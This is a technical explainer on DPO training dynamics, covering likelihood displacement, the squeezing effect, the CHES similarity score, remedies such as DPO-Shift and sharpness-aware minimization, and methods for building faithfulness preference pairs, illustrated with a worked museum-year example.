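The table also shows why the downward push needs the weight. The upward push fades as 1987 becomes more likely, because its effect on the logit of 1987 is proportional to one minus the probability of 1987. The corresponding factor for 1985 approaches one as 1985 becomes less likely, so without the weight the downward push would continue at full strength. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted version, which raises one log-probability and lowers the other. The resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over when asked to summarise forum posts. They attributed this to the unconstrained downward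 push and left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

With an independent logit for each response, raising the preferred one and lowering the rejected one by equal amounts, without DPO's weighting, would follow the same path as DPO, only faster, and would never produce nonsense. The nonsense must come from how a real network differs from this simplified model.

### What shared parameters change

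A network uses the same parameters to compute the logits for every token of every response to every input, instead of storing a separate logit for each complete answer. This sharing makes training useful, because with separate logits, training on an answer about one museum would not change the model's answers about the next document. Ren and Sutherland illustrate the sharing with a small network that reads handwritten digits. A step that trains it to recognise an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images, including some 9s.

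Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what sharing does to a preference pair. Write *g*<sub>w</sub> and *g*<sub>l</sub> for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and *C* for the step size times the weight. For a small step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\left(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$$

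The product *g*<sub>w</sub> · *g*<sub>l</sub> is positive when a change in the parameters that makes one response more probable does the same for the other. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives *C* times the squared length of *g*<sub>w</sub> − *g*<sub>l</sub>, which is never negative, so the margin grows or stays the same. The individual probabilities can go either way. The first row below comes from the museum table at the start of training, and the others use invented numbers:

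| ‖*g*<sub>w</sub>‖² | ‖*g*<sub>l</sub>‖² | *g*<sub>w</sub> · *g*<sub>l</sub> | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.36 | +1.30 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

A training step can lower the probabilities of both responses or raise them both. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) includes a toy case in which DPO drives both probabilities to zero. In some runs of *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which weakens the downward push on the dispreferred response, both probabilities rose because the upward push on the preferred response also raised the dispreferred one. Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred response had the larger gradient, which makes a joint fall more likely than a joint rise.

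### Shared tokens and response length

The two gradients overlap because the two responses share text. "It opened in 1987." and "It opened in 1985." begin with the same three tokens. For each of these tokens, the preceding text is also the same, so the two pushes cancel exactly. At the year, the preceding text is still the same but the tokens differ, and the update works as in the table of logits.

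The full stop comes next in both responses, but it follows 1987 in the preferred response and 1985 in the other. The model's predictions therefore differ, and the softmax terms no longer cancel. Suppose the full stop has a probability of 0.9 after 1987 and 0.8 after 1985, with one other token taking the rest, and suppose any change to the logits in one position carries over fully to the other. The upward push on the full stop is then weaker than the downward push, because the full stop was already more probable after 1987. Its log-probability in the preferred response falls by 0.02, on a scale where the year's rises by 1.3.

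One full stop has little effect, but 65 such tokens would cancel the gain from the year. Yuan and colleagues proved more generally that the preferred response loses more as the shared ending gets longer. They assume that the model gives the shared tokens at least as high a probability after the preferred word as after the dispreferred one. If the model gave the full stop a higher probability after 1985, the full stop would gain instead.

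In a test of the prediction, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of short posts. When the responses were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the preferred one became more probable. When both responses continued with "sentiment", the preferred one became less probable, and its probability fell further with the longer continuation "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of the identical words were closely aligned. However, the measured gradients for the longer responses still met the condition under which the preferred response should have become more probable, so the small-step formula explains the pattern better than it predicts the outcome of a whole training run.

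When two responses are worded differently throughout, the exact cancellation ends sooner. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis, gives the example of responses that begin "I think" and "I don't believe". Only the first position has the same preceding text in both. The thesis tests this in a toy model with 16 tokens that predicts each token from the one before. Upward pushes on random sequences spread the model's predictions more evenly. Adding equally strong downward pushes on other random sequences concentrated the predictions on a few tokens, an example of the squeezing effect. Random sequences are very different from real text, but the experiment confirms that equal and opposite pushes don't cancel over a sequence.

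Length matters because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. Suppose two 110-token responses have no wording in common. If every token of the preferred one becomes about 10% more probable and every token of the other about 10% less probable, the total change is 22 nats, enough to bring the weight down to 0.01. In the museum pair, nearly all of those 22 nats have to come from the year. The same beta therefore allows a much larger change to a single disputed word than to any one word in a long answer.

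Longer responses also tend to have larger gradients, since more tokens contribute to them. If the dispreferred response is much longer than the preferred one, the preferred response is more likely to lose probability along with it. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, this helps when the lengths are very different, but the average log-probability per token still fell for both responses in their SimPO runs.

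The weight is also the same for every token in a response. If a dispreferred answer contains four supported sentences and one false one, DPO lowers the probability of all five, except where matching text in the preferred answer offsets this.

### Separating the upward push from the downward push

Wang and colleagues measured what each push contributes over a whole training run. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO at a beta of 0.1 and collected the finished models' answers to prompts outside the training data. They then calculated whether a small step at earlier checkpoints, with only the upward push or only the downward push, would have made those answers more probable.

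On new prompts from the same dataset as the training pairs, the upward push on preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers. This agrees with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which found that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve and often matters more than the choice of dispreferred ones. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward push moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the downward push moved it away from them. Later in training, these effects were reversed.

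A push away from the final answers could be harmful or a useful restraint, since the final answers need not be the best ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the downward push early in one experiment and the upward push late in another. With either change, a judge preferred the model's answers less often, so the opposing push seems to be a useful restraint.

They then kept both pushes but gradually shifted the emphasis from the upward push to the downward one. This beat standard DPO on both models and on Llama3-8B, averaged over three runs each. The result is consistent with the removal experiments only if weakening a push can help even though removing it does harm. GPT-5.5 judged answers to general instructions, with no correction for length, so the improvement may not carry over to faithfulness.

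## Why can the preferred response become less likely, and what gains instead?

The DPO loss can improve while both responses in a pair become less likely, as long as the dispreferred one falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred responses' average log-probability from before training to after. Whether the drop matters depends on which responses gain probability. If "It opened in 1987." loses probability to "The museum opened in 1987.", the displacement is benign, because the page supports both. If the probability goes to an answer of 1991, which the page doesn't support, Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic.

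Some of the decline can follow from the mathematics without indicating a problem. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument from later work by Rafailov and colleagues. The log-ratio of the policy to the reference model, averaged over the reference model's own responses, equals minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive. Any change to the model therefore lowers the average log-probability of the responses it used to write. If the model has just had SFT on the preferred responses, they closely resemble its own output, so their probability can fall too. But the average covers everything the reference model writes, and preferred responses are only a selection from it, so their decline isn't inevitable.

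### One prompt and one token

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, to long responses or many training examples, and to the SFT that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues ruled out length and the number of examples as causes by running DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model was asked whether it agreed. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens.

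| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
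| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The second probability in each row reflects the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs. These drops range from 0.21 to 0.96. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the displacement was benign, because "Yes" lost probability to variants of the same word with a leading space or a lowercase letter. When the two tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability. For example, training OLMo-1B to answer "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes". The results were similar without the initial SFT and with IPO in place of DPO.

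### Why "No over Never" raises "Yes"

When every answer has an independent logit, the preferred response always becomes more likely, as the table of logits showed. A real model computes its logits from shared vectors. It turns the input and the text so far into one vector, the hidden embedding *h*. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, the unembedding *W*, and the token's logit is the dot product *W* · *h*.

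A DPO step changes both the unembeddings and the hidden embedding *h*. The change to the unembeddings has the same effect as in the table of logits. The step also moves *h* in the direction *W*<sub>w</sub> − *W*<sub>l</sub>, which points from the dispreferred token's vector to the preferred token's. This shift changes the logit of any token *z* in proportion to *W*<sub>z</sub> · (*W*<sub>w</sub> − *W*<sub>l</sub>).

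Invented vectors with two coordinates show how this can go wrong. Let the first coordinate run from negative to affirmative and the second from emphatic to mild. "No" is (−2, 0), "Never" is (−3, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 0). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, 1), which is milder but also more affirmative. For each unit that *h* moves along it, the logit of "Yes" rises by 2, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Never" falls by 4. If the unembeddings stay fixed, the probabilities change as follows:

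| Units moved | No | Never | Yes | Odds of No against Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 46 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 126 |

The odds that DPO trains on improve at every step, while the model goes from usually answering "No" to usually answering "Yes".

Razin and colleagues proved that, for one prompt and one-token responses, the log-probability of the preferred token falls faster the larger this quantity is:

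$$W_w \cdot W_l + \sum_{z \neq w,\,l} \pi(z \mid x)\; W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

The first term measures how similar the two tokens' vectors are. The second is large when the vectors of already likely tokens point in the same direction as the difference between those two vectors. The proof assumes training can set each hidden embedding directly, which isn't true of a real network. It still gives a plausible reason for the switch to "Yes", because unembeddings tend to represent aspects of meaning as directions, and subtracting two similar vectors can leave a direction that has little to do with what they share.

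### A similarity score for longer responses

In a longer response, the model predicts each token from a different hidden embedding, and a push at one position carries over to others with similar embeddings. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement then also depends on products between the embeddings of the two responses, each multiplied by a coefficient. They found that most of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

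$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big(\sum_{k} h_{w,k}\Big) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k'} h_{l,k'}\Big) - \Big\lVert \sum_{k} h_{w,k} \Big\rVert^2$$

Here *h*<sub>w,k</sub> is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token *k* of the preferred response, and *h*<sub>l,k'</sub> is the one from which it predicts token *k'* of the dispreferred response. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset, with no training.

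To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, then took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. They trained models on each group separately. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always produced more displacement, for every model. Preferred responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, although earlier work had proposed it as a warning sign.

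The score depends heavily on response length. For Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a long dispreferred response adds many positive terms. In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response is therefore often longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues normalised the score for length when they used it to filter data.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

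In the filtering experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests to refuse more of them. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe request in a set. A judge model marked which responses were refusals, and these were preferred over responses that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one.

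After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a competing goal of helpfulness can't explain the drop. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" over "Never".

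Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores turned the drop in refusal rates into a gain, but the rates fell again when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Pairs of two refusals were not the only cause of the drop, since training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced refusals.

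A similar problem could arise in grounding, though this is an inference from the refusal experiment. Suppose a developer collects questions that the guidebook page can't answer, and both of the model's responses say that the answer isn't on the page. If a reward model scores the politer one higher, DPO trains on two faithful abstentions, and probability could move to an answer that names an invented architect. Discarding pairs in which both responses abstain would be a simple precaution.

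### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland explained falling probabilities through the softmax function. As in the table of logits, a downward push on one output *l* lifts the logits of likely outputs more than those of unlikely ones. But an output gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. For a small step, the change for any output *k* other than *l* is

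$$\Delta \log \pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_k + \pi_l - \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

Suppose a fifth answer to the museum question, 1870, has a probability of 0.001, which comes out of the 0.20 for other years. The table compares a downward push on 1985 with an equal one on 1870, before multiplying by the step size:

| Answer | Starting probability | Log-change if 1985 goes down | Log-change if 1870 goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
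| 1987 | 0.200 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| 1985 | 0.500 | −0.34 | +0.16 |
| "The document does not say" | 0.100 | +0.26 | −0.24 |
| Other years | 0.199 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| 1870 | 0.001 | +0.16 | −1.34 |

Lowering the probability of 1985 frees a lot of probability, and every other answer gains. Lowering the probability of 1870 frees almost none, so 1985 can gain only by taking probability from the other answers. The faithful answer therefore becomes less likely and 1985, the answer from the model's memory, becomes more likely, although neither was the answer being pushed down.

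When a single small training step pushes down one output of a simple softmax classifier, that output is guaranteed to become less likely, and the most likely of the others is guaranteed to become more likely. Ren and Sutherland describe the remaining effects as trends. Outputs that start out likely tend to gain probability, while unlikely ones tend to lose it. If one output dominates the distribution, usually only that one gains. The effect is worse when the dispreferred output is already unlikely, because most alternatives then lose probability along with it.

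DPO keeps lowering the probability of dispreferred answers that are already unlikely because its loss uses log probabilities. Lowering the dispreferred answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the margin as much as raising the preferred answer's from 0.05 to 0.5. *Rethinking DPO* identifies this asymmetry as one reason the dispreferred response has a disproportionate influence on training.

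To look for the effect in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from general preference datasets. Other models or people had written the responses, so many were unlikely under the models being trained. During DPO, the log-probability of every type of response they tracked fell, including rephrasings of the preferred response. They also found the most likely token at each position, given the preceding text of the preferred response, and added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, which shows that predictions became more concentrated. It doesn't show which complete answers became more likely, because the model wouldn't actually write this sequence of top tokens as a response.

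One proposed remedy is to run SFT on both responses before DPO, so that the dispreferred one is no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering its probability. Before DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred this model to one with ordinary SFT in 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO on both models, ChatGPT preferred it in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. The gains had shrunk by the sixth epoch.

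The remedy, SFT on both responses before DPO, looks riskier for grounding. Ren and Sutherland note that both responses in a general preference pair are often reasonable, but the unfaithful response in a grounding pair is wrong by design. SFT on it teaches the model to ignore the provided text, which DPO then has to undo. If the unfaithful answer comes from the model's own memory, it is already likely, so SFT isn't needed to make it likely.

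### How the two explanations fit together

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) treat "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one thing. Separating them is more useful, because squeezing alone can't explain the one-token experiments. When OLMo-1B trained on "No over Never", "No" started with a probability of 0.85, so the downward push on "Never" should have moved probability to "No", the most likely other token. Also, when the upward push on "No" and the downward push on "Never" act at the same position, their softmax effects on all other tokens cancel, so explaining the rise of "Yes" requires the geometry of the embeddings.

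In longer responses, both mechanisms can operate. Once the wording of the two responses diverges, the upward and downward pushes act at different positions and no longer cancel. Similar hidden embeddings carry the downward push to the positions of the preferred response, where the softmax then shifts probability toward whatever was already likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes both factors in a theorem about a single DPO step. When the dispreferred response loses probability, it goes to the preferred response or to some other output, depending on their starting probabilities and on how similar their gradients are.

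The two accounts imply different choices of data. Ren and Sutherland's analysis favours dispreferred responses that the model is likely to write, while Razin and colleagues' analysis favours dispreferred responses that differ clearly from the preferred one. The refusal experiment shows that the first condition isn't enough, because the models had written both responses themselves.

### Answers that differ by one fact

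A faithful answer and an unfaithful one often differ by a single name or number, which makes their CHES score easy to work out. "It opened in 1987." and "It opened in 1985." have the same text before each of their first four tokens, so their first four hidden embeddings are identical. Only the embedding that predicts the full stop differs. If *S* is the sum of the four shared embeddings, *a* is the embedding after 1987 and *b* is the embedding after 1985, the score reduces to (*S* + *a*) · (*b* − *a*). The score is close to zero when the model represents the two sentences similarly, and it would be exactly zero if the sentences had no full stop.

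The highest possible score for two responses whose summed embeddings have the same magnitude is zero. Pairs that differ in only one fact should therefore rank among the most similar once response length no longer dominates the score. This follows from the formula but would need checking on a real faithfulness dataset.

A high CHES score may exaggerate the danger for these pairs, though. CHES sets every coefficient to one, but at the year the two pushes act on different tokens after the same text. With the museum's starting probabilities, the coefficient there is −0.36, so the similarity helps the preferred answer at that position. Razin and colleagues also found that pairs differing by only a few edits mostly did not show displacement. The remaining dangers are the smaller loss on any text after the year and the geometry of the year tokens.

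That geometry could matter if, for example, a model's unembeddings for years lay evenly along a line in chronological order. The direction from 1985 to 1987 would then also point towards 1991, and the change to the hidden embedding would raise 1991 relative to 1987 twice as fast as it raised 1987 relative to 1985. A developer would see the margin improve while the model moved towards policy B, which mostly answers with other years. Real models may arrange years differently, and many split a year into several tokens. A developer can check for this shift by sampling answers during training and counting how many give the year on the page, in any wording. That count also distinguishes benign displacement from harmful displacement, which the log-probability of one exact sentence can't do.

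Measurements from grounding are less direct. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the implicit rewards of preferred and dispreferred responses while training InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, on about 320,000 pairs. In some of the pairs, the dispreferred response came from a model that couldn't see the image. Under DPO, the reward of the preferred responses rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the reward of the dispreferred responses fell to about −25. Beta was 0.1, so the log-probability of the preferred responses was still about 20 nats higher than under the reference model. Huang and colleagues call this displacement, but it doesn't meet the definition used by Razin and colleagues.

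The DPO model got slightly worse at one visual test, POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. The 14-billion-parameter version's score fell from 88.5 to 86.9 after DPO, and the 8-billion-parameter version's score fell by a similar amount. Huang and colleagues argue that probability moved from what the image shows to what usually appears in text. They measured the rewards of the two responses and the model's attention to the image, but these measurements don't show which answers became more likely.

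In summarisation, DPO seems to work even when the preferred and dispreferred responses differ only slightly. *TrueBrief* (2026) used DPO to make small models more faithful, with dispreferred summaries that contained injected errors. Faithfulness got worse when those dispreferred summaries contained far more errors. If similarity were the main problem, adding errors should have helped. The squeezing effect might be responsible, because a heavily corrupted summary is also an unlikely one, but models may simply learn little about subtle errors from obvious ones.

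### Holding up the preferred response

The most direct remedy is to add a loss term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability, whatever the probability of the rejected one. The SFT term in the refusal experiment does this throughout training. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, so it isn't enough for the preferred response's probability to fall more slowly than the rejected one's.

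*Gradient-Gated DPO* compares several remedies on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 general preference pairs. The figures are changes in log-probability since SFT, in nats:

| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | −12.2 | −23.3 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
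| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

A fall of 11.9 nats makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. SFT on both responses had good win rates in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, but it didn't prevent that fall. It did protect unrelated responses somewhat. Displacement varied greatly between models. With LLaMA-7B, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by only 0.06 nats on the same dataset and raised it by 1.1 nats on UltraFeedback.

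### Weakening the downward push

DPO-Shift multiplies the implicit reward of the dispreferred response by a factor *f* below one. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, calculated that in a single step this changes the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to DPO, by an extra amount proportional to (1 − *f*) *g*<sub>w</sub> · *g*<sub>l</sub>, where *g*<sub>w</sub> · *g*<sub>l</sub> is the overlap between the two responses' gradients. The preferred response therefore becomes more likely than under DPO when the gradients point in similar directions, which they did for 71% of the test pairs on Llama-3-8B. The margin between the two responses is usually smaller than under DPO.

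With *f* at 0.95, the preferred responses in the test set had a perplexity of 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO, or an average probability per token of about 0.22 instead of 0.05. The effect on answer quality was less clear. On MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, the best DPO-Shift setting scored 6.74 on Llama-3-8B and DPO scored 6.51, but only 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO on that model and 3 of 16 on Qwen2-7B. Setting *f* to 0.5 gave clearly worse results than DPO on both models. When Yang and colleagues set *f* to 1.05, which strengthens the downward push, the model soon produced unreadable text.

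Gradient-Gated DPO weakens the downward push on a dispreferred response only after that response has become unlikely. It takes the geometric mean *s* of the response's token probabilities and multiplies the response's log-ratio by σ(50(*s* − 0.10)). The multiplier is close to one for likely responses, one half when *s* is 0.10, and less than 0.01 when *s* approaches zero. The preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

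The geometric mean works poorly for answers that differ by one fact. If the year in "It opened in 1985." falls to a probability of 0.001 while the other tokens keep theirs, the mean is still about 0.20. The multiplier stays at 0.99, so the loss keeps pushing on the year at nearly full strength. A variant that uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities would also miss one unlikely token in a long answer.

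ACPO, the method that Huang, Zhang and colleagues proposed for images, reduces the push once the margin reaches a target proportional to the combined length of the two responses. On InternVL3, the preferred reward settled near +10 with ACPO, compared with +2 under DPO, and the margin was slightly larger. The 14-billion-parameter version's POPE score rose to 89.2, above both DPO and the untrained model. This result is the most relevant to grounding, but it is hard for others to check because the training data are private.

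### Limiting confidence and curvature

A model that concentrates probability on its most likely answers will also be more confident when it is wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. Tuning includes SFT and other steps, so the increase can't be attributed to DPO alone, and the questions test factuality rather than grounding. But when they capped the DPO margin based on the model's uncertainty, confident errors on Mistral-7B fell by up to 35% compared with standard DPO.

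Sharpness-aware minimization changes the training step and leaves the loss itself alone. Before each step, it moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. Luo and colleagues do this only for the output layer, which adds 2% to 3% to the training time. In a softmax classifier with fixed features, they split the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the target, into components along the directions in which the loss curves. To a first approximation, each component *e*<sub>k</sub> changes in one step to

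$$e_k' = \left(1 - \eta\,\mu\left[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2\right]\right) e_k$$

where λ<sub>k</sub> is the curvature, μ is the squared length of the features, η is the step size and ρ̃ measures the short move made beforehand. Ordinary training has ρ̃ at zero. A downward push corresponds to a negative η, so the error grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is high. Luo and colleagues trace the squeezing effect to this growth. Giving ρ̃ the same sign as η slows it most in exactly those directions. In a run with Pythia-2.8B on summaries of forum posts, the preferred responses became more likely than under ordinary DPO, and the model's most confident responses stopped gaining.

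The answers improved modestly but fairly consistently. The Pythia summaries' win rate against the SFT model's summaries rose from 84% to 90%, and Mistral-7B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 19% to 23%. When the preliminary move was too large, the results were worse than with plain DPO.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts only from 80.5% to 77.0%, far less than the drop to 54.8% that Razin and colleagues had seen, which suggests that the damage depends strongly on training settings. The refusal rate was 81.4% with the sharpness-aware version, 84.6% after filtering out half the pairs by CHES score, and 93.2% with both. On the test prompts, the combination raised the rate from 72.3% to 87.7%. The reported test rates are all multiples of 1/65, so the test set probably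 had 65 prompts. If so, plain DPO reduced the number of test refusals by one, and the combined method increased it by ten.

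## How are preference pairs for faithfulness made?

A preference pair for faithfulness needs one answer that the context supports and one that it doesn't. Developers can insert errors into a good answer, correct the errors in an answer the model wrote, or have the model write several answers and rank them with a checker. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, call these methods hallucination injection, hallucination recognition and self-evolution. When developers insert errors, the model being trained usually writes neither answer. When they correct errors, it writes the dispreferred one, and when they rank answers, it writes both. This matters because DPO reduces only the errors that appear in the dispreferred answers, and a model that didn't write those answers may never make those errors.

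### Inserting errors

Suppose a developer changes the year in "It opened in 1987." to 1870 and uses the altered sentence as the dispreferred response. The label is certain to be right and takes almost no work to produce. But the model would answer 1870 only once in a thousand times, and its usual mistake is 1985. If each answer has an independent logit, raising the logit of 1987 by 2 and lowering that of 1870 by 2 raises the probability of the faithful answer from 0.20 to 0.65 and lowers that of 1985 to 0.22. If 1985 were the dispreferred answer instead, the same logit changes would give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.04. Training on an inserted error therefore makes the model's own error less likely only indirectly, by raising the logit of the right answer. Yang and colleagues make the same objection to POVID and HALVA, two earlier methods that insert errors into image descriptions.

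The *TrueBrief* pipeline inserts errors into good summaries in two stages. First, it finds names, dates and other entities and has a language model replace them with similar but false ones. Llama-3.1-8B then paraphrases some sentences and adds details that the source doesn't contain. It rewrites one sentence at the light setting and at least half of them at the heavy setting.

For the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, GPT-4o judged 73% of the statements in its summaries faithful when the training data had no inserted errors. Replacing entities alone gave 71%, adding light rewriting gave 77%, and adding heavy rewriting instead gave 71%. *TrueBrief* attributes the drop with heavy rewriting to style. A heavily rewritten summary sounds different from the original, so the model can learn to tell the two apart without checking either against the source.

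*TrueBrief* also compares using one dispreferred summary per preferred summary with using three. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, using one scored 77%, treating the three as separate pairs scored 74%, and two loss functions that combine the three scored 74% and 73%. This is weak evidence that fewer is better, because the standard deviations for the DPO variants were 4 to 5 points. The extra summaries also included the heavily rewritten ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the number of dispreferred summaries from their quality. One of the combined losses also divides the sum of three log-ratios by four, which weakens the downward push by a quarter, much like DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.75.

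The advantage of DPO over SFT disappeared in larger models. Both methods scored 93% with 3 billion parameters and 96% with 7 billion. Larger models may already avoid the obvious errors that a pipeline like this can insert, though a difference would be hard to detect with scores so close to 100%.

### Mixing grounded and ungrounded predictions

Inserted errors are more useful if they resemble what the model would write when it ignores the context. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, produce such errors by switching between two models during generation. The grounded model sees the context, and the ungrounded one sees only the text written so far. Each token of the dispreferred response comes from

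$$y^-_t \sim (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_{\text{grounded}}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}, x) + \alpha_t\,\pi_{\text{ungrounded}}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t})$$

where α<sub>t</sub> is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.5, a coin toss decides at every token which model writes next. The result is fluent text that follows the context in some places and drifts away from it in others. The preferred response is a reference text from the dataset.

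Duong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to describe tables and got the best results with α between 0.4 and 0.6. Low values made both the preferred and the dispreferred responses less likely, and the model began to repeat itself. High values made the dispreferred text so easy to recognise that the model learned little beyond what SFT had taught it. Five annotators compared 125 pairs of table descriptions and found the DPO model's description more faithful in 40% of cases and the SFT model's in 15%, with ties in the rest.

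Duong and colleagues attribute the failure at low α to the similarity of the two responses. Wrong labels probably contribute too. Nobody checks whether a mixed response contains an error, and when α is 0, the dispreferred response is the model's normal output. DPO then lowers the probability of faithful and unfaithful sentences alike.

In *RAC*, Kebir, Guigue and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to clarifying questions, which a search system asks when a query is ambiguous. Such a question is unfaithful if it offers the user something that the retrieved passages don't cover. A general pretrained model often fails to write a clarifying question, so Kebir and colleagues fine-tuned their ungrounded model to write one from the query alone. Its questions have the right form but may have nothing to do with the passages. In the museum visitor's case, this version would be more useful than the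 original, because an ungrounded model given the visitor's question can supply 1985 from memory, while a model given only "It opened in" might write any year.

The table shows two automatic measures of how well the questions fit the passages in ClariQ, a dataset of ambiguous queries:

| Training | AlignScore | PARENT recall |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.3 | 53.2 |
| DPO, ungrounded text from the general pretrained model | 50.8 | 50.7 |
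| DPO, ungrounded text from the fine-tuned model | 52.4 | 55.8 |

With poorly made dispreferred questions, DPO did worse than no DPO. Even the better ones brought only modest gains. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's question in 28% of ClariQ cases and the SFT model's in 23%, and the difference between the models wasn't statistically significant on one of the four datasets. The mixing also has limits. Kebir and colleagues give examples for a query about angular cheilitis, a skin condition. With α at 0.8, the mixture produced advice about soapy water and an old razor blade instead of a question. With α at 0.7, the value in their main experiments, the example reads more like something a user would type than like a clarifying question.

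Mixing mainly targets statements that a model makes out of habit. It is less suited to misreadings, such as giving the year a museum was extended as the year it opened. These errors come from the grounded model, so they appear in the pairs only as often as that model makes them. Developers can also change the document and keep the answer the same, which targets conflicts between a document and the model's memory.

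### Correcting the model's own errors

If the model answers 1985 and someone changes the year to 1987, the resulting pair targets exactly that mistake. The pair doesn't address errors the corrector overlooks. A corrector can also introduce new errors. Yang and colleagues show an example in which GPT-4V, the OpenAI model they used for corrections, described things that weren't in the image.

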